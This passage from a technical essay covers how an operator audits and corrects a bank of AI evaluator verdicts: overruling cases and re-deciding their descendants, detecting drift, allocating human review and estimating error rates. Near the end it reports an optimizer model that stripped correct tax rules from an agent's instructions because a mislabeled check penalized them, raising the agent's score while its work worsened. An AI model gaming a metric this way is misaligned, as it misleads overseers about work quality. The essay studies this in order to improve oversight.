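| Llama 4 Scout, household chores | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 46.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household chores | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0 | 47.3 |

Storing the advice did harm in all four settings, but this doesn't show that old errors were being repeated. Stored advice could also do harm because it suits the old task better than the new one.

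The evidence that harmful abstractions produce harmful descendants is weaker. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou flagged a stored abstraction if the agent's success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the abstraction than on tasks where it didn't. In most of six settings, abstractions with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 points. The researchers present this as an association, not proof of cause. Agents may retrieve certain abstractions mainly on hard tasks, which would make those abstractions and their descendants look harmful. The researchers also give no group sizes and had not checked the totals against the underlying logs.

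Maintaining stored rules instead of discarding everything had mixed results. One comparison system deleted the worst fifth of its well-tested rules every two rounds. Compared with the system that kept its abstractions, it did better in only one of six settings and worse in four, though the two also differed in how they searched for and wrote rules. Having GPT-5.5 approve each rule before storage worked better, raising success on the shopping tasks from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding those approved rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

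Stored rules can still help when they are correct, and discarding all of them gives up that benefit. On 30 tasks in another simulated environment, an agent succeeded 23% of the time without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones.

These results are a reason to be careful with the evaluator's rationales in a case bank. A mistaken approval mostly affects similar cases, while a rule about who pays the phone bill can affect any case where a parent pays one. The operator could store the evaluator's rationales in the audit log and show later runs only rationales that the panel wrote. Reviewers could then use the log to find every case that relied on the phone bill.

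The comparison with agents is limited because a trajectory's outcome comes from the task environment, while an AI verdict is itself a judgment. A strict version of Anti-Persistence would therefore keep each case's facts and the panel's verdicts but discard the evaluator's own labels, which means keeping AI verdicts out of the bank.

### Overruling one case, step by step

An operator who stores AI verdicts needs a way to withdraw a verdict and undo its influence on later ones. Suppose the approval in the curious father's case was the last verdict stored on day 13. By day 30, the evaluator has decided nine cases with that case in view. It has decided another 20 with one of those nine, or one of their descendants, in view, so the father's case has 29 descendants.

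1. **Mark the case as overruled**, with the date and the people responsible. The old approval stays on record.
2. **Record the reason and the replacement verdict.** The panel refuses the request because curiosity alone doesn't justify reading a seventeen-year-old's private messages. The reason helps reviewers judge whether the ruling also affects a parent with a vague worry.
3. **Stop showing the old approval as good authority.** If the father's case appears among the precedents again, it has the panel's refusal as its label.
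4. **Find the descendants through provenance.** The software lists the nine cases that had the father's case in view, then every case that had one of those in view, and continues until it finds no more. It suspends all 29 at once, so that the evaluator can't re-decide one affected case by following another.
5. **Re-decide the descendants without the old approval**, starting with the oldest. Each case returns to the bank once it has been dealt with.
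6. **List the training labels made under its influence.** These are the 30 verdicts that the developer may have used to reward or penalize the assistant.

Suppose five of the nine direct descendants change to refusals. The other four remain approvals because of other facts, such as threats that a parent had already seen. Because their labels haven't changed, cases that descend only through those four don't need a new decision. If eight of the 20 further descendants are such cases, the evaluator re-decides the other 12, and six of them change. The panel's ruling and the 21 new decisions have then corrected 12 wrong approvals. Deleting only the father's case would have left the other 11 in the bank.

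Some verdicts will change by chance. In the refund experiments by Yao and colleagues, 14.7% of decisions changed on a simple repeat. At that rate, about three of the 21 would change by chance alone, so the operator should run each case several times.

Re-deciding cases doesn't correct the evaluator's own tendency to approve curious parents. Including the panel's refusal among the precedents could correct it, but might also lead the evaluator to refuse a parent with a serious reason. The panel should therefore judge a sample of the re-decided cases itself.

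The training labels are harder to fix. If the developer hasn't used them yet, the operator can replace the 12 wrong ones. Otherwise the developer could retrain the assistant from an earlier version or add corrected examples, and then test it on new requests from curious parents. The 12 labels are less than 1% of the 1,500, but they all train the assistant to respond the same way to similar requests.

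Twenty-nine descendants is manageable, but the number grows quickly as a case ages because each descendant gains its own. If every search picked five precedents at random, a case stored at the end of day 13 would have about 30 descendants by day 30, while one stored at the end of day 4 would have roughly 400, or a quarter of the bank. Searching by similarity would keep the descendants closer to the original case, but early mistakes would still take the most work to undo.

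### How lawyers and older AI systems trace reliance

Courts don't reopen every decision that relied on an overruled case, so lawyers have to check for themselves. *LegalBench* (2023), a set of legal reasoning tests for language models, notes that a lawyer citing a case must make sure it is still "good law." In the United States, lawyers usually do this with Shepard's or KeyCite. These citators list the later decisions that cite a case and flag any that overruled, criticized or distinguished it. KeyCite also warns about some cases that relied on a decision a court has since overruled. The equivalent in an AI evaluator's case bank is finding the stored verdicts that relied on an overruled one.

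A citator depends on judges naming the cases they used. Software can log every precedent the evaluator saw, which makes the list more complete. But the log doesn't show whether the evaluator followed a precedent or distinguished it, which a judge's opinion usually explains.

Since the 1970s, AI researchers have built programs that track which conclusions depend on which premises. In the truth maintenance system that Jon Doyle described in 1979, a program stores each conclusion with its justifications. If a premise fails, the program finds the conclusions that relied on it and withdraws those with no other valid justification. Suppose a travel program records that a hotel has a free room, recommends the hotel, and plans a trip around it. When the hotel sells out, the recommendation and the plan both lose their support, so the program withdraws them. Johan de Kleer's 1986 version recorded the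 sets of assumptions behind each conclusion, so a program could compare what followed with and without a given assumption.

In such a system, a justification means that the premises are enough for the conclusion. Provenance in a case bank means only that the evaluator saw a precedent, which may not have influenced the verdict. The software can therefore automatically find the verdicts that a mistaken precedent may have affected, but someone has to decide those cases again to learn which verdicts should change.

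Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply truth maintenance to the memories of language-model agents. When new evidence replaces a memory, their system marks the old memory as superseded and follows its links to other memories that depended on it. Across 100 test cases with three questions each, the complete system answered 3 of 300 questions wrong, compared with 11 when it did not follow the links. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

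This was an easy test of tracing. Each case had only six old memories, and the model saw up to five entries at a time, and those nearly always included the new evidence. The researchers also supplied the links between memories. In a bank of 1,700 cases, the evaluator might see a verdict that relied on an overruled case without seeing the overruling, so following the links could matter more there.

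The experiment shows more clearly why the old verdict should stay on record. A comparison system that rewrote outdated memories answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, while the complete system got them all right. If an operator replaced the father's approval with a refusal, nobody could later explain why nine other parents had received approvals.

### If nobody recorded the precedents

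Without provenance, the operator knows that the father's case was wrong but not which later cases it influenced. Any of the 850 cases the evaluator has stored since then could be a descendant. Re-deciding all of them would take about 40 times as many decisions as the 21 in the example.

The operator could re-decide only the later cases most similar to the father's. This would probably find most of the cases that the father's influenced directly, since the search chose his case for its similarity to them. It would be less reliable for cases influenced indirectly. If the approvals had drifted from curious parents to curious grandparents and then to a sports coach, the coach's case might no longer resemble the father's. The operator would also re-decide many similar cases that the evaluator had judged without seeing the father's.

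The operator may be able to reconstruct the missing record. If the bank is append-only and every case has a date, software can restore the bank as it stood before each of the 850 judgments and repeat the search. This requires no new moral judgments, but it works only if the operator still has the original embedding model and case descriptions. Saving five case numbers with each verdict would have been much easier.

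### Do models respect the mark?

The procedure above removes the old approval from the search. It would be simpler to leave it there, marked "overruled", and rely on the evaluator to give it no weight, but experiments on related tasks suggest that this would be risky.

Models can have trouble recognizing an overruling. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested five models on US Supreme Court opinions that explicitly overruled earlier cases. When asked which cases an opinion had overruled, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right for 73% of 236 pairs and GPT-5 for 71%. When the question named both cases and asked whether one had overruled the other, GPT-5 was right 75% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 42%, mostly because Gemini answered "unknown." The opinions were long, with a median of more than 17,000 words, and newer models may do better. A case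 bank can avoid this task by recording whether each case has been overruled in a separate field, so the evaluator doesn't have to infer it from the text.

A model may follow outdated information even when the prompt makes clear which version is current. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two small open models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. With the current statement and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers swapped one unrelated statement for an outdated version of the current one, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and 87.8% for Qwen3 14B. In all 50 errors, the model gave the outdated answer.

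Part of this effect may come from the models' prior knowledge. The current statements were invented and often contradicted well-known facts. One named Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the outdated statement correctly named Pierre Beaumarchais. An overruled verdict could have a similar advantage, because the evaluator that gave it may still favor it.

Other tests of agent memory showed the same weakness. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) reports that models and memory systems frequently reused invalid memories. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents retrieved the latest value in 55 of the harder episodes but acted on it in only 30 of them.

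Whether a model catches an outdated memory also depends on how the request is phrased. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice that new information has invalidated an old memory when nobody says so. For example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 55.2% of the time overall. On the simpler updates, it recognized 92% of outdated facts when asked about them directly. When the user's request assumed the old fact was still true, it resisted the mistake only 30% of the time. A parent who writes "since I'm allowed to read his messages" might mislead an evaluator in the same way.

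Chao and colleagues also built a memory system that marks entries as active or stale when new information arrives and prevents stale entries from being used as current facts. With this system, GPT-4o mini's score rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. The system also searches for other memories that the new information might affect, so the improvement can't be attributed to the marks alone.

*PACMI* has more direct evidence on visible marks, because the entries shown to the model included their status. On 100 questions that wrongly assumed an old fact was still true, the complete system made 3 errors. It made 50 when Wang, Liu and colleagues removed a component that checked the question for outdated assumptions and told the model what had changed, so the marks alone were apparently not enough. A comparison system that showed the model more entries, without such marks, made only 29 errors.

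None of these experiments involved moral verdicts, where the evaluator might give more weight to an explicit ruling by the panel. An operator could test this by showing the evaluator the same precedent with its old label, with the old label marked "overruled," and with only the panel's replacement. Until a test shows that the mark works, it is safer to show the evaluator only the replacement and keep the overruled label for reviewers.

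### Deletion, expiry and rollback

Overruling takes more work than the alternatives. The table compares them on the father's case and its descendants, which include 12 wrong approvals.

| Method | Effect on the 12 wrong approvals | What the bank loses | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the father's case | Removes 1 | The facts of his case and the record of the mistake | Almost nothing |
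| Delete it and all its descendants | Removes all 12 | 18 sound verdicts | Provenance |
| Overrule it and re-decide its descendants | Corrects all 12, if the new decisions are right | Nothing | Provenance, 21 new decisions and the panel's time |
| Let AI verdicts expire after 14 days | Removes each in turn, starting on day 27 | Every older AI verdict, sound or not | Dates, and fresh decisions to replace expired cases |
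| Restore the bank from the end of day 12 | Removes all 12 | 888 other cases | Daily snapshots or dated records |

The harm from deleting a precedent depends on what else the bank contains. In *Remembering to Forget* (1995), Barry Smyth and Mark Keane studied which cases a case-based reasoning system can delete without losing the ability to solve problems. They defined a case's coverage as the problems it can help solve. The system can safely delete a case if other cases cover all the same problems. They called a case pivotal if it solves a problem that no other case can, and the system should delete pivotal cases last. The only precedent on AI companion transcripts would be pivotal. If its verdict is wrong, deleting it leaves the evaluator with no close precedent, while replacing its label corrects the mistake and keeps the coverage.

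Smyth and Keane assumed that the stored solutions worked. In a bank of ethical verdicts, a wrong verdict that applies to many requests has wide coverage in their sense, which makes it more harmful. An operator can use coverage to choose which sound cases to remove when the bank gets too large, but not to judge which verdicts are sound enough to keep. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) notes that many systems avoid deletion when storage is cheap, so they don't lose rare but essential knowledge.

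Expiry dates suit practices that change, such as location sharing. Unlike the fading scores that Lam and colleagues propose, a fixed date removes a mistake no matter how often the evaluator uses it.

But a mistake can outlast the expiry date if it causes new wrong verdicts that become precedents themselves. Suppose each wrong case causes an average of m new wrong verdicts before it expires. If m is below 1, the errors eventually stop, after an average of 1/(1 − m) wrong cases including the first. That is two cases at m = 0.5 and five at m = 0.8. If m is above 1, the errors can continue indefinitely even though no single case lasts more than 14 days. The father's case led directly to five wrong approvals, so an operator could not rely on expiry to stop the errors that followed from it.

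Rollback restores the whole bank to an earlier state and doesn't require provenance. To remove the father's case, the operator would have to return to the end of day 12 and lose 900 cases, 870 of them unrelated to it. Any panel verdicts added since then would also disappear unless the operator put them back. The evaluator could judge the 900 cases again, but it might repeat the mistake unless the panel's refusal was already in the bank.

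Restoring the precedent bank from an earlier snapshot isn't worthwhile for one bad verdict. It makes more sense when a single fault, such as a badly worded instruction or a faulty new version of the evaluator, has affected most of the cases since a known date. Tracing each case separately could then take more work than starting again from the last sound snapshot. The operator would also need to save matching versions of the evaluator and the assistant, since restoring the bank doesn't undo training.

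## Where should human review go when people disagree?

Before an operator can overrule a precedent or roll back a bank, someone has to decide that a verdict was wrong. In the invented bank, seven panelists do this. They have time to review about 60 cases a month, while the evaluator decides 1,500. The panelists will often disagree with each other too, so the operator needs to decide what counts as a mistake before choosing which cases to send them.

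### Errors, disagreements and changes of mind

Suppose the evaluator approves a father's request to read his daughter's messages and share them with the family, but all seven panelists would have refused. That approval is clearly an error by the operator's standard. Suppose it also approves a mother's request to see only the names of her fourteen-year-old's contacts, and the panel splits four to three. At least three panelists would have supported either verdict, so calling this approval an error would overstate how much the panel agrees.

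If the operator stored only an approval, this divided question would still look settled to the evaluator in later runs. The operator could instead store the vote as the label, such as "four to three for approval," or leave the case out of the search.

People's views also change. Suppose the panel refused in spring to let a parent track a sixteen-year-old's location, and by autumn the evaluator approves such requests. If the panelists weigh the reasons on both sides again and now approve the request too, their standard has developed and the new verdicts match it. If nobody decided on the change, it is drift. The panel's approval is weaker evidence if the panelists have been reading the evaluator's verdicts, which may have changed their minds. A second panel that hadn't seen those verdicts would be a better test.

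A seven-person panel's vote can also misrepresent how much the wider public agrees. If the public were evenly divided, a random panel of seven would still split six to one or vote unanimously an eighth of the time. If 80% of the public would refuse a request, only 58% of panels would produce six or more refusals. A second panel is therefore worth convening for a precedent that the evaluator uses often.

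People may also disagree along group lines. Chen and Zhang measured accuracy against each group's own judgments, so people who had been targets of toxic posts could have a different standard from people who had only seen them. If the four panelists who approve the mother's request are parents and the three who refuse are not, using the majority label treats the parents' view as everyone's. The operator can at least record who voted which way.

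### Tracking movement with a fixed set of cases

To detect drift, the operator can keep 100 cases that the panel has judged out of both the bank and the training data. Every week, the evaluator judges each case 20 times without precedents and 20 times with precedents from the current bank. The cases stay the same, so a different mix of requests can't explain a change in the verdicts.

| Verdicts without precedents | Verdicts with precedents | Likely explanation |
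|---|---|---|
| Same as before | Changed | The bank has changed, or the software that searches it has |
| Changed | Changed | The evaluator's model or instructions have changed |
| Changed | Same as before | The model has changed, but the precedents are keeping its verdicts in place |
| Same as before | Same as before | No movement in the evaluator, though people's views may have moved |

If the bank of stored cases seems responsible for the change in verdicts, the operator can repeat the test with a saved copy of the old bank and the current search software. If the verdicts return to their earlier pattern, that is evidence that the stored cases caused the change.

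Some changes in approval rates will be random. If each case is run 20 times a week, a single case's rate has to change by as much as 31 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The average over all 100 cases varies much less, so a change of about 3 points would stand out. But the average can stay the same while approvals rise on one kind of request and fall on another, so the operator should also count the cases whose rates changed a lot.

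Changing only the model can change an AI evaluator's verdicts. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) traces this drift between model versions in AI peer review and finds that it persists under three changes to the prompts and client software. The twenty models in the study also used a narrow range of scores, giving a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while human reviewers did so in 60 of 72. An evaluator that uses so few scores might change considerably before its scores showed it, which is a reason to measure approval rates over repeated runs.

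Changes in the instructions can have the same effect. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulated a drifting judge by replacing its model with a smaller one and, separately, by telling the original model to choose the lower score whenever it was torn between two. An operator who saw only falling scores might blame the assistant for a change in the evaluator.

People need to label the fixed set, because models that check one another can become more consistent while moving away from human judgment, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns. The operator should also regularly replace some of the cases, since the old ones may be in a new model's training data. For the same reason, *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* recommends testing AI reviewers on papers accepted or rejected after the model was trained.

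The set also stops being a fair test if developers use it to improve the evaluator. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an AI judge of code quality whose instructions were tuned on 15 software directories until it matched the reference scores 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 directories, the same instructions matched only 51.9% of the time. Part of the drop may come from the reference scores themselves, because people scored only the original 15 directories and a model calibrated to those scores supplied the other 39.

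Wahi's later system, PROCTOR, set aside some test cases at the start and reported only the overall pass rate on them, so the model that rewrote the instructions never saw which cases had failed. The largest of these sets had 19 cases. Most had four to eight, so one case could move the pass rate by 12 to 25 points. An operator with 100 fixed cases would have a much better measure, as long as nobody used the individual results to adjust the evaluator.

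### Reviewers revise their criteria as they judge

The panel's standard can change as it works. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners use a tool for building automatic graders. The participants marked a model's outputs as good or bad, and the tool looked for grading rules that matched their marks. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria, and some went back and changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

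They conclude that people can't fully specify their criteria before they have judged any outputs. That is a strong claim to rest on nine people and one practical task, but it is at least as plausible for moral questions. A panelist may approve location tracking in her third case, then decide after reading thirty more that it matters whether the teenager knows. If she would now refuse the third case, her old label misrepresents her view, and an evaluator that refuses it will appear wrong.

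The operator could show each panelist some of her earlier cases again, without her old answers. If the panelists change their answers on 8 of 40 repeated cases, an evaluator that disagrees with a single panelist's label on 20% of cases disagrees with her no more often than the panelists disagree with themselves. The operator can then show each panelist both of her answers and ask which she stands by, to find out whether the changes are considered or careless. Keeping both answers, with their dates, lets the operator score the evaluator against both the earlier standard and the current one.

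Telling the evaluator about the new standard may not be enough to change its verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test in which researchers reversed the criteria for grading health answers without changing the answers. The verdicts should have reversed every time, but they reversed in only 16.8% of pairs for one model and 32.2% for another. Some of the reversed criteria may have been poor because a small language model wrote them, although the researchers checked them by hand. After the panel revises its view of location tracking, the operator should therefore run the fixed set again with the revised labels.

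### Choosing which cases people see

The operator has several ways to spend the panel's time.

| Cases people review | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Every new verdict | Nothing enters the bank unchecked | Takes more than 58 hours of panelists' time a day |
| A random sample | Gives a fair estimate of the wrong share | Most of the cases will be sound, and many will rarely come up again |
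| Verdicts on which the evaluator is inconsistent | Finds questions that need a human answer | Misses mistakes the evaluator makes every time |
| The most frequently retrieved cases | Corrects the labels with the most influence | A case may already have done harm by the time it stands out |
| The first verdicts on a new question | Can stop a bad start from spreading | Somebody has to recognize that the question is new |

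People also tend to disagree on borderline cases, which are the intuitive choice for human review. Reviewing them will show the operator which questions are contested but will uncover fewer plain errors.

A rough way to compare cases is to estimate how many later mistakes a review would prevent. If p is the chance that a label is wrong, r is the number of times the evaluator will see it again, and c is the chance that a wrong label spoils a later verdict, the expected number is

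p × r × c.

Suppose c is 0.1. A borderline case with a 40% chance of being wrong that will come up twice more has a value of 0.08. A routine case with a 10% chance of being wrong that will come up 40 times has a value of 0.4, five times as much. The formula leaves out errors that spread through later precedents, and including them would usually widen the gap.

Retrieval records can show which past cases influence the evaluator most. If the 60 most frequently retrieved cases supplied 30% of the precedents the evaluator saw, the panel could review that 30% in one month. Reviewing 60 random cases out of 1,700 would cover about 4%. The experiment by Yao and colleagues on refunds and insurance claims also supports reviewing the most frequently retrieved cases, since reversed labels distorted decisions about twice as much when they were on the cases the search ranked highest.

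### Reviewing early

A new case has no retrieval record, but some evidence suggests that early human input helps most. Chen and colleagues tested this in the stores where nine of the first ten records were false. While a model added 150 answers of its own to a store, the researchers added 5, 15 or 45 true records, all at the start, at even intervals, or all at the end. The table shows the share of runs in which most records in the store were false at the end.

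| True records added | All at the start | Evenly spaced | All at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

The false version won 47% of the time when no true records were added, and adding 45 at the end did not change that. Adding five at the start worked as well as adding 45 at even intervals.

This is probably because the model reads early records more often. It saw eight records at each step, so a new one had a 73% chance of being among them when the store held 11 records, but only about a 5% chance when it held 150. A true record that arrives late also has to compete with the false ones the model has already written.

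Each percentage in the table comes from only 15 runs, so a difference of one run is worth about 7 points. The invented facts in those runs were also unusually favorable. In the 220 runs of Chen and colleagues' main experiment, which had no added records, 79% ended mostly false. Adding 15 records at the start gave a benefit of 27 points, short of their target of 33. The ranking of the schedules was more consistent. With 220 runs for each schedule and budgets of 45, 75 and 120 records, the average share of false records was always lowest in stores that received the added records early and highest in those that received them late.

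These experiments also differ from a case bank because the researchers added correct answers instead of reviewing the model's own. For the invented bank, the lesson applies mainly to questions that no seed case covers, such as the AI companion transcripts. The panel could judge the first few transcript requests itself and add its verdicts to the bank before the evaluator's own verdicts formed a majority.

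The drawback is that panelists' criteria are least settled when a question is new. If Shankar and colleagues are right, the panel is most likely to revise its first labels on the transcripts, which would also be the most influential. The panel could judge the first ten requests as they arrive and review them again after it has seen thirty. That would add ten case reviews, or about five days of the panel's time.

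### How many cases an audit needs

Targeted review is good for finding mistakes, but the operator needs a random sample to estimate how common they are in the whole bank. If reviewers check a random 200 of the 1,500 AI-labeled cases and find 14 wrong, the estimated error rate is 7%. The 95% interval is roughly 4% to 11%, so the bank could contain about 60 to 170 wrong cases. Halving that interval would take about four times as many reviews.

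A random sample of 300 cases with no mistakes suggests that fewer than about 1% of all the cases are wrong, which in a bank of 1,500 could still mean about 15. If a share p of the cases is wrong, the chance that n random cases are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 cases, that chance falls below 5% when p is above about 1%.

A random sample can miss rare questions. If eight of the 1,500 cases concern AI companion transcripts, a sample of 200 has about a one in three chance of containing none of them. An operator who cares about that question has to sample it separately.

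The panel also doesn't have time for all seven members to judge every case in the sample of 200. That would take 233 hours, and the panel's 60 cases a month take only 70. Instead, one panelist could judge each case, which takes about 33 hours. If her verdict differs from the evaluator's on 30 cases, the other six panelists can judge those in another 30 hours. Suppose at least six of the seven reject the evaluator's verdict on 14 of them. Those 14 are errors, and the other 16 are disagreements within the panel or one panelist's unusual opinion.

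This shortcut misses an error when the first reviewer is the one person who agrees with the evaluator. Under the six-of-seven standard, that happens at most one time in seven if the operator assigns reviewers at random. Finding 14 errors therefore suggests there are no more than about 16 in total.

The operator can combine random and targeted review by recording each case's chance of being chosen. Suppose the evaluator was inconsistent on 100 of the 1,500 cases. Reviewers check all 100 and find 30 errors, then check a random 140 of the other 1,400 and find 7. Each of those 140 cases represents ten, so the estimate for the whole bank is 30 + 70 = 100 errors, or 6.7%. Dividing the 37 errors found by the 240 cases reviewed would give 15%, which is too high because inconsistent cases are overrepresented.

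### Using AI verdicts to stretch a small human sample

A method called prediction-powered inference uses a small human sample to correct an average from a much larger AI-labeled one. In its simplest form,

estimate = average AI verdict on the large sample + average of (human verdict − AI verdict) on the small sample.

Suppose the operator wants to know what share of requests people would approve. The evaluator approved 60% of the 1,300 cases that nobody reviewed. On the 200 reviewed cases, it approved 62% and the reviewers approved 52%, so it was too permissive by 10 points. Subtracting those 10 points from 60% gives a corrected estimate of 50%.

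Combining the evaluator's verdicts with the 200 human verdicts gives a more precise estimate than using the human verdicts alone. If the evaluator and the reviewer disagreed on 30 of those 200 cases, the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary between samples, falls from about 3.5 points to 3.0. Without the evaluator's verdicts, reviewers would have to judge about 280 cases to get the same precision. When reviewers split on a question, the operator can also record the human verdict as a fraction, such as 4/7, instead of a yes or no.

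In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) used a version of this method to estimate how many of a search engine's top four results were relevant. This version multiplies the AI terms by a number between 0 and 1, so that a poor AI judge counts for less. Adding 60,000 queries judged by Claude 3 Sonnet to 30 judged by people reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50.

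About 48 human-labeled queries would have given the same precision, by the usual rule that precision grows with the square root of the sample size, so the 60,000 AI judgments were worth about 18 human ones. Divekar found that 3,000 AI judgments worked almost as well as 60,000. The amount of human labeling therefore still limits what an operator can learn, and *PRECISE* (2026), the full paper behind this work, calls the human-labeled set a major bottleneck.

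The correction works even if the AI judge is badly biased, but it requires the human sample to resemble the large one. The 200 seed cases wouldn't qualify, because people chose them before the month's requests arrived. Divekar also warns that changes over time can spoil the correction, so last year's human verdicts may give a wrong estimate of this year's bias. Most such methods assume that earlier results didn't influence which cases people labeled. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes newer extensions that relax this assumption. These would suit an operator who sends reviewers wherever they have been finding mistakes.

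The method can measure the errors in a bank of precedents but can't identify which verdicts to remove. It can show that the evaluator's approval rate is 10 percentage points too high, for example, without showing which approvals are wrong. It also can't make the estimate of the evaluator's error rate more precise if the only predictions come from the evaluator, which in effect predicts that it made no errors. A second model could predict which verdicts people would reject. If it missed the same errors as the evaluator, the human sample would still correct the average, but the estimate would be little more precise than one from the human sample alone.

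### Whether reviewers should see the evaluator's verdict

All these calculations assume that reviewers give their own opinions. Shankar and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to trust AI systems too much, so a panelist who sees "APPROVE" at the top of the page may look for reasons to agree. This research is about general trust in AI, so it is only indirect evidence about moral review, and it doesn't measure how far a panelist's verdict would move.

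Even a moderate pull toward the evaluator's answer would badly distort an audit. Suppose 14 of the 200 sampled verdicts are wrong, but reviewers who see the evaluator's answer go along with half of the mistakes. They would report 7 errors, or 3.5%, with an interval of about 2% to 7%. Reviewing more cases this way would only make the operator more confident in the wrong figure.

An operator can measure how much seeing the evaluator's verdict sways reviewers by showing it to them on a random half of the cases. If they disagree with 28 of 200 verdicts when they judge blind and 12 of 200 when they see the verdict first, the difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 14. With half as many cases, the same difference could plausibly be due to chance.

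Blind review takes more time. If a panelist needs ten minutes to judge a case blind but three to check the evaluator's verdict, 200 cases take about 33 hours instead of 10. She also can't use the evaluator's reasons, which may mention something she overlooked, such as the privacy of the teenager's friend.

The operator can recover that help by having her record a verdict before she reads the evaluator's reasons. If she then changes her mind, the operator should keep both answers. Her first answer belongs in the audit because it is independent of the evaluator. Her final answer may be the better precedent, especially if she can name the fact that changed her mind. Blind review matters less for factual checks. A reviewer can safely see the evaluator's summary when she is checking the boy's age in it against his mother's original message.

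### When the stored human label is wrong

An operator who gives human labels priority must also ensure that the bank records them correctly. Wahi describes a bug that reversed some labels from people who review commercial contracts. Each reviewer had marked whether a clause broke the rules and explained why. The software that loaded these records looked for specific text and, when it was missing, stored the clause as compliant, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation.

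One agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction required. The AI agent that Wahi was testing correctly pointed this out, but the agreement had been labeled compliant, so the AI judge marked the answer as a false alarm. An optimizer, a model that rewrote the agent's instructions to raise its score, then removed the tax rules from those instructions. The agent's score improved while its work got worse. This is one engineer's account of a production system, so it shows that the problem can happen but not how often.

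The human reviewer in that case was right, but the stored label was wrong. The same fault could do more damage in a case bank where seed cases outrank the evaluator's own verdicts. If the panel refused a request but the software stored an approval, the evaluator would have to approve every matching request. A gate that rejected verdicts contradicting the seed cases would then block correct refusals. If the same software had loaded the fixed set, those refusals would look like errors there too.

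A reviewer can check for this by comparing each stored label with the panel's written reasons. At a minute per case, checking all 200 seed cases would take less than three and a half hours. If a label contradicts the reasons, the operator can correct it immediately, since the correction restores what the panel decided. If the label matches the reasons but the panelists now think they were mistaken, they need to judge the case again.
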